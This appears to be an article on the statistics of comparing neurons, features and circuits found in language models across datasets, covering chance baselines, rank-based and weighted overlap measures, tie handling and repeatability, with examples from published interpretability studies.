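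A third option is to divide the observed overlap by the overlap expected by chance. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, trains a model further so that one behaviour depends on fewer edges, and repeats this with three random seeds. The paper compares circuits across seeds rather than datasets, but the baseline works the same way. It is the overlap between two random sets of edges with the same sizes as the real circuits.

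| Behaviour | Median edge IoU between seeds | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated pattern | 0.83 | 243 |
| Completing a Python docstring | 0.76 | 45 |
| Choosing a verb that agrees with its subject | 0.68 | 59 |
| Naming the person who receives something | 0.53 | 205 |

The docstring circuits agree much better than the circuits for naming the recipient, but their multiple of chance is less than a quarter as large. Docstring circuits had up to 1,877 edges and recipient circuits at most 169, and larger circuits share more edges by chance. The highest possible multiple is 1 divided by the chance IoU, which is about 200 when each set contains 1% of the pool, 19 when each contains 10%, and 4 when each contains 40%. A multiple of chance is therefore hard to interpret without the IoU itself.

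### Matching the layers

All these calculations assume that every unit was equally likely to appear in each list. Suppose the researcher's model has 20 layers of 500 neurons, and both of her lists come entirely from the same layer. The pool is then effectively 500 neurons, and two random lists of 100 would share 100 × 100 / 500 = 20 on average. About one random pair in ten would share at least 25, so the p-value for her overlap of 25 rises from less than 10⁻²⁸ to about 0.1. Kuncheva's index falls from 0.24 to 0.06. The overlap mainly reflects the shared layer, and is little evidence that the two datasets depend on the same neurons within it.

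In practice the concentration is usually weaker. To account for how the neurons are spread across layers, she can multiply the two lists' counts in each layer, divide by the size of the layer, and add up the results. If 60 neurons on each list come from one layer and the other 40 are spread evenly over the remaining layers, the expected overlap is about 7.4. If the lists favour different layers, the expected overlap can be less than 1.

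Kabakibo and colleagues matched layers by design, taking the same share of neurons from every layer, so their chance values need no adjustment. Senthil Kumar used layer matching to test function, replacing each attention head that fed directly into a circuit's output with another head from the same layer. Accuracy fell by a median of 0.62, and 30 of the 32 circuits did no better than guessing, so the particular heads mattered and not just their layer.

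Matching layers does not account for neurons that score highly on almost any text. If 20 neurons make the top 100 on every dataset, two otherwise random lists share about 20.6 neurons, even if those 20 are scattered across the model. More generally, if neuron i has probability pᵢ of making each list, the expected overlap is the sum of pᵢ² over all neurons. This sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so any unevenness shared by both datasets raises the expected overlap. This unevenness is hard to predict with a formula, so researchers have to measure it by running the same selection method on something else.

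### Untrained networks

One possibility is to run the method on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any overlap comes from the inputs, the architecture or the selection method.

Mueller, Xia and Linzen (2022), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, did this for subject–verb agreement. They studied mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, and XGLM, a multilingual model that predicts the next word. They scored each neuron by activation patching, using pairs such as "The doctor near the cars" and "The doctors near the cars". For each sentence structure, they selected the 30 neurons with the largest effect on the choice of verb.

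Within English, the lists for different sentence structures overlapped significantly in both models. In an untrained mBERT, the overlap was close to zero, as expected by chance, since two random lists of 30 from mBERT's 9,984 neurons share only 0.09 neurons on average. This agreement shows that the simple formula for random sets was an adequate baseline here.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, got a very different result. They studied Mistral 7B on various kinds of text and ViT, an image classifier, on 20 categories of images. They scored each neuron by comparing its average absolute activation on one category with its average on a general reference dataset. They measured what share of the neurons selected for one category were also selected for another, and did the same in a randomly initialized copy of each model.

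The trained and untrained models had similar patterns of overlap but different amounts. In Mistral, training lowered the overlap between most kinds of text, but related sources, such as two collections of medical papers, overlapped as much as before or more. In ViT, the two categories of vehicle overlapped little before training and considerably more after it. Pochinkov and colleagues take the similarity between trained and untrained models as weak evidence that networks contain useful structure before training. A simpler explanation is that two collections of medical papers contain many of the same words, and even a random network turns similar inputs into similar activations.

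The scoring methods probably account for much of the difference between the two studies. Mueller and colleagues scored neurons by their effect on the choice of verb, and an untrained network has no real preference between verbs, so its highest-scoring neurons are close to arbitrary. Activation-based scores still reflect the input when the weights are random, so an untrained baseline is especially informative for them. Pochinkov and colleagues used only one random initialization per model and compared the patterns mostly by eye, so their study does not measure precisely how much of the overlap training adds.

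### Unrelated tasks and texts

Researchers also need to compare the trained model's neurons between datasets that share only what they want to rule out, because an untrained network can't show which neurons the trained model uses for everything.

Mueller and colleagues tested whether their agreement neurons just tracked words that often occur together. They built one dataset from common pairs such as "coaxial cable" and "police officer", and others from plausible descriptions such as a red apple. The top 30 neurons for these datasets had no or almost no overlap with the top 30 for agreement in English. The overlap between agreement structures therefore can't come from neurons that help predict any likely word.

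Their comparisons between languages include another baseline, the overlap between lists for different sentence structures. In XGLM, the English and French lists overlapped no more for the same structure than for different structures, which suggests that the neurons common to both languages are involved in agreement in general. In mBERT, most of the overlaps between languages were not significant. In both models, the overlaps between languages were much lower than the overlaps between structures within one language.

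Mueller and colleagues also repeated the analysis with shorter, more common words in the same sentence structures. If the neurons responded only to grammar, both analyses should have found almost the same neurons. The overlap was substantial but smaller than that, so part of the overlap in the main analysis may come from repeated vocabulary.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applies the idea to features. The researchers took paragraphs on many topics, together with their translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They compared the IoU between each paragraph and its translation with the IoU between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Unrelated paragraphs also share features, because some are active on most text in those languages. The extra overlap between translations comes from their common content, which may include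 names and numbers that look the same in both versions, as well as meaning.

### Same-domain and cross-domain tasks

Han and colleagues made the most extensive comparison of this kind, with 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. Tasks in different domains act as a baseline for tasks in the same domain. They report the results at four cutoffs, to which the formula for random sets adds a chance value:

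| Cutoff | IoU by chance | Mean IoU, different domains | Mean IoU, same domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 0.025% | 2.4% | 12.8% |
| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 3.0% | 12.9% |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 4.7% | 9.8% |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 10.2% | 14.1% |

Han and colleagues describe the neurons for different domains as largely distinct. An IoU of 3.0% does mean that few neurons are on both lists, but it is also 60 times the chance value. The neurons for all four domains are mostly in the middle and later layers, but this explains only a small part of the overlap above chance. If the neurons were spread evenly over just a quarter of the layers, the chance value would still be only about 0.2%. Some neurons apparently matter to tasks in several domains, or to any task in the form of a prompt and an answer. Nearly every pair of tasks would therefore seem related if the baseline were random sets, but only pairs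 from the same domain stand out when the baseline is the overlap between tasks from different domains.

As the cutoff loosens, the ratio of same-domain to cross-domain overlap falls from 5.4 to 1.4. Han and colleagues attribute this mainly to weaker, less specialized neurons joining the lists, and partly to the fact that large sets always overlap more. Subtracting the overlap expected by chance at the 5% cutoff raises the ratio only from 1.4 to 1.5, so the second effect explains little of the fall.

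They also checked whether the neurons affect performance. While the model worked on one task, they replaced the activations of the top 0.1% of neurons for another task with the values from an input that had a different correct answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks were from the same domain and 2.5 points when they were not. The gap was widest for formal reasoning (32.0 points against 3.0), and the ratio was highest for language (20.4 points against less than 0.5). For social reasoning, the drops of 7.9 and 2.0 points did not differ significantly in statistical tests.

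### Shuffled labels

Han and colleagues tested the difference between average same-domain and cross-domain overlap by randomly reassigning the domain labels among the 46 tasks, while keeping every set of neurons and every IoU the same. They recalculated the difference after each of 10,000 shuffles. The real labels gave a larger difference than nearly all the shuffled ones (p < 0.0001).

This method needs no assumption about layers or about how likely each neuron is to make a list, because every shuffle uses the real sets. It also accounts for the dependence between pairs of tasks. Each task belongs to 45 pairs, so one unusual task can affect many IoUs at once, and shuffling whole tasks keeps those IoUs together. The test shows whether overlap depends on the grouping, but not whether it is higher than chance, because the result would be the same if all the overlaps were high or all were low.

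A chance baseline also can't explain why tasks in one domain share neurons. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks use the same prompt template, with two worked examples before the question, and a common template could produce a common set of neurons. Shared vocabulary could too, since the social tasks are all about people and feelings. The comparison with GPT-2 is useful here because GPT-2 has learned the vocabulary but can't do the reasoning, and the three kinds of reasoning did not separate in it. An untrained network would have been a weaker control because it hasn't learned the vocabulary either. But GPT-2 is also far smaller than the other models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning ability.

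The average also gives the domains unequal weight. Formal reasoning has 20 of the 46 tasks and therefore 190 of the 290 same-domain pairs. Its mean IoU is the highest of the four domains, at 14.2%, and that of social reasoning is the lowest, at 8.6%. Same-domain and cross-domain overlap differed significantly for each domain separately, though the result was weakest for social reasoning (p = 0.0165).

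### Significance and size

A statistically significant overlap can be very small. In the researcher's example, two lists of 100 neurons that shared four would give a p-value of 0.018 but an IoU of only 0.02. The p-value also depends on the size of the pool. Mueller and colleagues calculate that two random lists of 30 neurons have an 8.6% chance of sharing at least one in mBERT. The same formula gives about 3.5% for XGLM, which has 25,600 neurons. A single shared neuron would therefore be significant in XGLM but not in mBERT, although the IoU would be 0.017 in both.

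Researchers who want to know how much two tasks have in common need the size of the overlap, a baseline for the low end, and the overlap between two samples of the same data for the high end. They can use the p-value only to judge whether they can rule out the particular kind of chance that the test models.

### Testing many pairs

A study with many datasets involves many comparisons, and some will be significant by chance. In *Same Neurons, Different Languages*, Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues (2022) looked for neurons that carry grammatical information in 43 languages, for 14 categories such as number, gender and tense. They used mBERT and two sizes of another multilingual model, XLM-R. Their "neurons" are the entries of the last layer's output vector, which has 768 entries in mBERT. For each category in each language, they trained a classifier to find the 50 most informative entries, then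 compared these entries between every pair of languages that have the category.

On average, about 10 of the top 50 neurons (20%) were the same in both languages. Two random lists of 50 from the 768 neurons would share 3.3 on average, so the overlap is about three times the chance value. The IoU is 0.11, compared with 0.03 by chance. All the candidates come from one layer, so the baseline needs no adjustment for layers.

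For grammatical number alone there were 666 pairs of languages, so at a threshold of 0.05 about 33 would be significant even if every list were random. Stańczak and colleagues used the Holm–Bonferroni method to prevent this. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, here 0.05/666, or 0.000075. If the p-value is below that threshold, the method compares the next one with 0.05/665, and so on until one fails. The chance of any false positive among all the tests is then at most 5%.

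The correction makes it much harder for an overlap to count as significant. By the hypergeometric formula, a single pair of languages in mBERT, tested alone, needs 7 shared neurons to be significant, and the average overlap of 10 would have a p-value of 0.0008. If the correction was applied within each category, a pair in the number category needs 12, so an average pair would fail even though its overlap is three times the chance value. In mBERT, 40% of the pairs for number were significant, 15% for gender and none of the 105 pairs for mood. Some of the pairs that fail may still share more neurons than expected by chance, but we can't tell from the study which ones do.

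The share of significant pairs is also hard to compare between categories. Polarity, which distinguishes negative from positive forms, has only three pairs of languages, so 8 shared neurons would be enough for the first pair to reach significance. A category with hundreds of pairs needs more overlap for its first pair to do so.

Comparisons between models have a similar problem. The larger XLM-R has 1,024 candidate neurons and the smaller one has 768, so the overlap expected by chance is lower in the larger model, at 2.4 neurons instead of 3.3. For number, 10 shared neurons would then be enough for significance, instead of 12. The share of significant pairs for number rose from 51% in the smaller model to 74% in the larger one, and part of that rise may come from the lower threshold. For gender, the share fell from 32% to 19% despite the lower threshold, which fits Stańczak and colleagues'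 finding that languages generally share fewer neurons in the larger model.

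## When the order of the units matters

The researcher scores all 10,000 neurons, then applies a cutoff to get a set of 100. The set doesn't include the scores, so the first neuron counts the same as the hundredth, even if its score is fifty times as high. If she ranked the neurons by absolute score, a neuron that helps the model reach the right answer also counts the same as one that hinders it.

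Suppose the five most important neurons on one dataset are A, B, C, D and E, in that order, and on another dataset they are E, D, C, B and A. The IoU is 1, although the neuron that matters most on one dataset is the least important of the five on the other. Shorter lists reveal the difference:

| Depth | Top of the first list | Top of the second list | Shared fraction | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
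| 1 | A | E | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, B | E, D | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, C | E, D, C | 1/3 | 0.20 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D | E, D, C, B | 3/4 | 0.60 |
| 5 | A, B, C, D, E | E, D, C, B, A | 1 | 1 |

This also happens with real data. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (2021) compares the words that matter most to two sentiment classifiers with different random starting weights. For one film review, both classifiers had the same top five words, so the IoU was 1. Their order was "fable", "infectious", "cultural", "balance", "an" for one classifier and "cultural", "balance", "infectious", "fable", "an" for the other.

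### Rank correlation

The usual way to compare two orders is a rank correlation. If gᵢ is the difference between unit i's ranks on the two datasets, and n is the number of units, Spearman's correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ gᵢ² / (n(n² − 1)).

Kendall's correlation uses pairs of units instead. If C pairs are in the same order on both datasets and D pairs are in opposite orders, it is

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

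Both are 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and 0 on average for random ones. ABCDE and EDCBA score −1 on both. In the film review, five of the ten pairs of words are in the same order and five are reversed, so τ is 0.

A rank correlation doesn't need a cutoff, so it is a useful check on an overlap computed with one. Li and Subramani report a mean Spearman correlation of only 0.36 between the two scoring methods' scores on the same example, so the choice of cutoff alone doesn't explain why the methods selected such different heads and MLPs for the same task.

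Both correlations require the two rankings to contain the same units. The researcher can't compute either from her two lists of 100, because 75 neurons on each list are missing from the other. She could rank all 10,000 neurons by their scores instead, but most of them hardly matter to the task, and *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) points out that Kendall's correlation gives every rank the same importance.

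Suppose the top 100 neurons are the same on both datasets, in the same order, and the other 9,900 have no effect on either, so noise determines their order. Kendall's τ is then only about 0.02, because 98% of all pairs consist of two irrelevant neurons. τ can also be high when the two top-100 lists have no neuron in common. If the top 100 neurons on dataset A rank 101st to 200th on dataset B, those ranked 101st to 200th on A are the top 100 on B, and the order is otherwise the same, τ is above 0.999.

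### Average overlap and rank-biased overlap

Other measures keep the order but put more weight on the top of the lists. Let A_d be the shared fraction of the two top-d lists. Average overlap is the mean of A_d over all depths from 1 to the length of the lists. *How Many Topics?* (2014), which measures how stable topic models are, traces it to work by Fagin and colleagues. For ABCDE and EDCBA it is

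(0 + 0 + 1/3 + 3/4 + 1) / 5 = 0.42,

and for the film review it is 0.53.

Average overlap gives more weight to disagreements at the top of the list, because a unit in first place is included at every depth, while a unit in fifth place is included only from depth 5. Swapping the first two letters of ABCDE lowers the average overlap with the original from 1 to 0.8, while swapping the last two lowers it only to 0.95. Kendall's τ falls to 0.8 in both cases.

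Zero means something different here than it does for a correlation. Two random orders of five letters have an average overlap of 0.6, so 0.42 is below chance. The value is never 0 when both lists contain the same units, even if one is the reverse of the other.

Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, introduced rank-biased overlap (RBO) for lists that are incomplete or have only some members in common, such as the results of two search engines. It is a weighted average of the shared fractions at all depths:

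RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d,

where the sum starts at d = 1 and p is a number between 0 and 1. The formula describes someone who reads down both lists together and, after each rank, continues to the next with probability p. On average this person reads 1/(1 − p) ranks. A small p puts nearly all the weight on the first few units:

| p | Average depth read | Weight on depths 1 to 10 | Weight beyond depth 100 | ABCDE and EDCBA |
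|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 99.9% | about 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 0.003% | 0.36 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 10% | 37% | 0.41 |

The last column uses only five depths, with the weights rescaled to sum to 1. As p approaches 1, the value for the five letters approaches their average overlap of 0.42.

If the researcher chose p = 0.9 for her lists of 100, depths 51 to 100 would have only about 0.5% of the weight. With p = 0.99, more than a third of the weight would be beyond the end of her lists, so she would need the full rankings or an estimate of how the overlap continues. RBO has no sharp cutoff, but p still determines how much of the list matters, so a paper needs to report p.

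RBO can show agreement that is not apparent from IoU. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. They extracted circuits twice from the same model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. In a model with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, the IoU was about 0.8, but random selections would have scored 0.75–0.77 because the top ten included most of the available groups. RBO with p = 0.9 was 0.86–0.88, compared with about 0.4 for random orders, so the two extractions agreed closely on which groups came first.

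### Agreement on the most important edges

Measuring agreement over a whole ranking can favor a different method than measuring agreement only at the top. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) compared two fast ways to score the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small: edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to edges, and EAP-IG, their refinement of EAP with averaged gradients. They also computed exact scores by patching each edge separately. They did this for six tasks, including subject–verb agreement and completing phrases such as "Tirana, the capital of".

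EAP's ranking of all edges had a higher Kendall correlation with the exact ranking than EAP-IG's did. But in lists of up to about 50 top edges, EAP-IG generally shared more edges with the exact ranking. EAP-IG's circuits were also at least as faithful as EAP's on all six tasks, and on the capital-city task their faithfulness was higher by 0.2 or more at every circuit size. Hanna and colleagues conclude that Kendall's correlation is a poor guide here because most edges are nearly irrelevant to any circuit.

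They also computed the Pearson correlation, which uses the scores themselves instead of the ranks. It was higher for EAP-IG on every task. This is consistent with the result for short lists, because a few edges with very large scores strongly affect a Pearson correlation but barely affect Kendall's.

The better overlap at the top probably explains only part of the difference in faithfulness. For subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits did not work at all until they had 1,000 edges, partly because EAP gave a low score to the edge from the input to the first MLP. Hanna and colleagues found that at about 250 edges, EAP's circuit began to overlap more than EAP-IG's with the circuit from exact scores, yet it was still much less faithful. Leaving out one edge of 250 lowers the shared fraction by only 0.004, however much the circuit depends on that edge.

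Scoring errors near the cutoff can be equally hard to see in a correlation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared attribution patching with exact scores for attention heads and found Kendall's τ between 0.35 and 0.72 across several models and tasks. Correcting for how the gradient changes with the activation hardly altered these correlations, but it improved the selection of heads around the cutoff.

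One of their examples is a GPT-2 head that detects repeated words and helps the model work out which of two people receives something. It ranks 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates that effect by a factor of 4.4. The known circuit has 20 heads, so a top-20 list from attribution patching leaves this one out, even though moving one of GPT-2's 144 heads by 20 places changes τ by only about 0.004. The correction moves the head up to 12th.

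### Using the scores

Hanna and colleagues suggest comparing circuits with a measure that takes each edge's score into account, and they ask researchers to publish these scores. The simplest such measure is the weighted Jaccard index. If unit i has score xᵢ on one dataset and yᵢ on the other, and no score is negative, it is

Σ min(xᵢ, yᵢ) / Σ max(xᵢ, yᵢ).

This measure equals the ordinary IoU when every score is 0 or 1. *Evaluating Explanatory Capabilities of Machine Learning Models in Medical Diagnostics* (2024) uses it to compare how much importance different explanation methods give to the same medical variables.

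Suppose neurons X, Y and Z score 8, 1 and 1 on dataset A, and 1, 1 and 8 on dataset B. The top three are the same, so the IoU is 1, but the weighted index is (1 + 1 + 1) / (8 + 1 + 8), or 0.18. Suppose instead that on dataset B, X scores 8 and two other neurons, V and W, score 1 each. The two top-three lists share only X, so the IoU is 0.2. The weighted index is 8 / (8 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.67, because the same neuron has most of the importance on both datasets.

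The result is meaningful only if a score of 2 means the same thing on both datasets. At a minimum, this requires the same model, the same scoring method and the same measure of output. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, the average gap between GPT-2's raw scores for the right and wrong names is 3.80. In another, the average gap between its probabilities for the right and wrong verbs is 0.16. An edge could score higher on the first task just because the scales differ.

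Even when scores are on the same scale, they may be larger on a dataset where the model is more confident. If every neuron scored exactly twice as high on dataset B as on dataset A, the weighted index would be 0.5, even though the pattern would be identical. To prevent this, the researcher can divide each score by the total for its dataset. The index then compares each neuron's share of the total importance, so a difference in the totals doesn't affect it. *CoIR* (2024), a benchmark for code search, divides word counts in the same way before it compares the vocabularies of two datasets.

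Dividing by the total does not remove the influence of thousands of unimportant neurons. Suppose 100 neurons on each dataset score 1, and the other 9,900 score 0.02. The unimportant neurons then make up two-thirds of the total score. Even if the two sets of 100 have no neuron in common, the weighted index is 0.51. She can avoid this by first setting scores below some minimum to zero, which brings the index to 0. The minimum is another cutoff, but a neuron just above it contributes little to the result, so the exact cutoff matters less than it does for IoU.

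### Units with opposite effects

A neuron with a score of +2 on dataset A and −2 on dataset B helps the model on A and hinders it on B. If the researcher ranks neurons by absolute score, this one may be on both lists and count as shared, but if she ranks them by signed score, it is near the top for A and near the bottom for B.

Hanna and colleagues ranked edges by absolute score because they wanted circuits to include parts that reduce performance as well as parts that improve it. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used a benchmark that ranks edges by signed score to find circuits that perform well, and by absolute score to find circuits that behave like the full model. They found that ranking by absolute score could include too many harmful edges even when the goal was to match the full model, so they reserved part of each circuit for the edges with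 the highest positive scores. Two studies could therefore select different sets of edges from the same scores.

When comparing datasets, it is better to include the sign in each neuron's label, so that "neuron 40, positive" and "neuron 40, negative" count as different members. If 5 of the researcher's 25 shared neurons have opposite signs on the two datasets, she has 20 matches among 180 distinct labels, and the IoU falls from 0.14 to 0.11. The same labels work for weighted Jaccard, which can't handle negative numbers. Each neuron gets one entry for its positive score and one for the size of its negative score, so opposite effects add nothing to the sum of the minima.

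A neuron's score can change sign between datasets even when the neuron does the same thing in both. A neuron that makes plural verbs more likely after any subject will have a positive score on a dataset of plural subjects and a negative score on a dataset of singular ones, because the score measures support for the right verb. A researcher would need to look at the neuron's effect on particular words to see that its behavior is the same.

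Sampling noise can also change the sign of an edge's score. Nikankin and colleagues found that, among edges with scores that were not close to zero on average, 9.1% had both positive and negative scores across ten samples of one task in GPT-2, and 6.5% did in a Qwen model on another task. They therefore resampled the data and kept only edges whose average score was reliably positive or reliably negative.

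### Ties and near-ties

Many scores, such as counts, take only a few values, and all the autoencoder features that are never active on a dataset have an activation score of zero. When several units are tied at the cutoff, something other than their importance has to determine which ones make the list.

Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one that had 75% of its weights fixed at zero. They scored each of the 1,024 attention heads by the number of circuit connections that pass through it, and took the top ten. Many heads had the same count. When the software broke ties by the heads' position in the model, the IoU was 0.67 on examples that both models got right. When they broke them at random, it was 0.03. The circuits and scores were identical in both analyses, so almost all of the apparent agreement came from the order in which the software listed the heads.

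They also ranked the heads with a different score that produced no ties at the cutoff, and the IoU was about 0.006, close to the 0.005 expected by chance. A low IoU is unsurprising for two separately trained models, but the inflation could occur just as easily when comparing heads found with two datasets in one model.

Suppose that on each dataset 60 neurons clearly belong in the top 100, and the same 400 other neurons tie for the remaining 40 places. If the software breaks ties by taking the lowest-numbered neurons, it adds the same 40 to both lists. The IoU is then at least 40/160, or 0.25, even if the two groups of 60 share no neurons. If it breaks ties at random, each tied neuron has a 1 in 10 chance of making each list, so on average 400 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 4 of them appear on both, and the IoU is about 0.02 if the groups of 60 share no neurons.

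Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found the same kind of inflation when they broke ties between search results by document ID. One of their versions of RBO uses the calculation above at every depth, which gives the average over all orders of the tied units without listing them. They recommend this version when one ranking serves as a reference for the other. Otherwise, they recommend a version that also corrects for the information lost through ties.

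*Tie Handling Is Part of the Evaluation Protocol* (2026), a study of recommender systems, compares several ways to break ties. One of them sorts tied items by a reproducible code computed from a random seed and the labels of the user and the item. For neurons, the code would have to depend on the dataset too. If it depended only on the neuron's label, tied neurons would be in the same order on both datasets, and the overlap would be inflated as it is when the software breaks ties by position.

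Near-ties cause a milder version of the problem. If the neurons ranked 90th to 110th have almost the same score, small changes in the data determine which of them make the top 100, and a neuron ranked 101st counts the same as one ranked 9,000th. *CIRCUS* (2026) uses a range of cutoffs instead of one and records the share of cutoffs at which each edge survives. The researcher could also recalculate the overlap with the top 90 and the top 110. If the result changes substantially, it depends on neurons she can't reliably rank.

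### Overlap at every cutoff

A single cutoff can also determine which tasks seem most alike. Suppose the most important neurons for three tasks, in order, are

- addition: A, B, C, D, E, F
- subtraction: A, B, U, V, W, X
- multiplication: D, E, F, A, B, C.

The IoU with addition depends on how many neurons a study selects:

| Neurons selected | Addition and subtraction | Addition and multiplication |
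|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 1 |

Comparing only the top two neurons would suggest that addition resembles subtraction and has nothing in common with multiplication, while comparing the top five would make multiplication the closer match. Both results would be correct for the same rankings. Average overlap favours subtraction, by 0.65 to 0.38, but only because it gives more weight to the top of the lists. It does not show that addition and multiplication use the same six neurons.

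Researchers should therefore plot the overlap against the number of units selected, k, instead of reporting it for a single k. Hanna and colleagues did this for every k from 1 to 400, which is how they found that EAP-IG's advantage was limited to short lists. Li and Subramani repeated their analysis at five cutoffs from the top 1% to the top 30%. A logarithmic scale for k helps, because the most important units would otherwise be squeezed into a small part of the plot. The plot should also include a line for the overlap expected by chance, which rises with k.

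A curve that starts high and then falls suggests that two datasets share their most important units and differ in the less important ones. A curve that starts low and climbs well above the chance line suggests that many of the same units matter for both datasets, but to different degrees. Marking the smallest k at which each dataset's top k units reproduce most of the model's behaviour also helps, because overlap beyond that point mostly involves units that hardly matter to the task.

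## How much overlap the same data gives twice

The researcher's two lists would rarely be identical even if both datasets came from the same source. Each importance score is an average over a limited number of examples, so a fresh set of examples changes the scores a little, and some neurons cross the cutoff. The repeatability of a dataset is the overlap between lists made from fresh samples of it. This overlap is the upper reference point for judging her 25 shared neurons.

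Suppose the neuron lists from two fresh samples of one dataset have an IoU of 0.5, and the lists from two different datasets have an IoU of 0.45. With 100 neurons per list, the first pair shares about 67 neurons and the second about 62. The overlap between datasets is almost as high as the overlap within one, so 0.45 is weak evidence that the model handles the two datasets differently. It would be strong evidence if fresh samples of one dataset had an IoU of 0.95.

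### Repeatability as an upper limit

Let pᵢ be the probability that neuron i makes the top 100 on a fresh sample of dataset A, and qᵢ the probability that it does so on a fresh sample of dataset B. On average, two samples of A share Σpᵢ² neurons, two samples of B share Σqᵢ², and one sample of each shares Σpᵢqᵢ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

Σ pᵢqᵢ ≤ √(Σ pᵢ² × Σ qᵢ²).

The average overlap between the datasets therefore can't exceed the geometric mean of their repeatabilities. For lists of equal length, it reaches this limit only if every neuron is equally likely to make the list on both datasets. Dividing the observed overlap by the limit shows how much of the possible agreement the datasets achieve:

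| Shared by two samples of A | Shared by two samples of B | Upper limit | Shared by A and B | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 75 | 77.5 | 25 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 28 | 29.0 | 25 | 0.86 |

In the first case, the two datasets clearly select different neurons. In the second, sampling noise accounts for most of the disagreement. But the ratio is uninformative when repeatability is very low, because if all the lists were close to random, every pair would share about one neuron and the ratio would be near 1 whatever the model does.

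The researcher can also test whether two datasets differ by more than sampling noise. She draws several separate samples from each and compares the average overlap between datasets with the average overlap within them. She then shuffles the samples' dataset labels, as Han and colleagues did with their domain labels, and repeats the comparison. With three samples of each dataset, there are ten ways to split the six into two groups of three, so the p-value can't be below 0.1. With four samples of each, there are 35 splits, and the p-value can be as low as 0.029.

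### Resampling and fresh samples

A researcher with only one dataset can estimate its repeatability by splitting it into two halves that share no examples or by using the bootstrap. The bootstrap draws as many examples as the dataset contains, putting each one back before drawing the next, so a resample repeats some examples and leaves out about 37% of the dataset on average.

Splitting a dataset in half and bootstrapping it give different correlations. Suppose the neurons' true scores have variance V, and the limited number of examples adds noise with variance s to each neuron's average score. The scores from two fresh samples then have a correlation of V / (V + s). Each half has half as many examples, which doubles the noise variance, so the correlation between halves is V / (V + 2s). Two bootstrap resamples correlate more strongly than two fresh samples, at (V + s) / (V + 2s), because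 both contain the noise in the original dataset.

The table shows what this means for top-100 lists from 10,000 neurons if the scores are normally distributed:

| Comparison | Correlation if V = s | Shared neurons if V = s | Correlation if V = 0 | Shared neurons if V = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bootstrap resamples | 0.67 | 24 | 0.50 | 13 |
| Two fresh samples of full size | 0.50 | 13 | 0 | 1 |
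| Two halves | 0.33 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The bootstrap overstates repeatability, while splitting the data understates it. In the last two columns, all the neurons are equally important, so any ranking reflects only noise, yet two bootstrap resamples still share 13 neurons. Real scores often include a few very large values, which would raise all these overlaps, but the order of the overlaps should stay the same.

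If the scores from two halves have correlation r, the standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the correlation between two full-size samples as 2r / (1 + r), so 0.33 becomes 0.5. The correction applies to correlations between scores, not to IoU. The best option is a pool of examples large enough for several separate samples of the size the study uses.

### Repeatability of circuits in three language models

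Méloux, Peyrard and Portet (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits change when the data change. They used EAP-IG to find circuits in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The tasks were naming the person who receives something, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a phrase such as "from the year 1142 to the year 11" with a later year.

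They varied the data by bootstrap resampling, by generating new datasets of the same kind, and, except for the verb task, by paraphrasing the prompts. The table gives the mean IoU between the edges of the resulting circuits.

| Task and model | Resampled | New datasets | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient, GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Recipient, Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Recipient, Llama Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
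| Later year, Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Later year, Llama Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Verb, GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Verb, Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – |
| Verb, Llama Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| Mean | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Circuits from two resamples of one dataset agree much less than circuits from two new datasets. This is surprising because the resamples contain many of the same examples, so their circuits should agree at least as well. The averages cover different tasks, but that does not explain the gap, since the means over the five combinations that have all three values are 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80.

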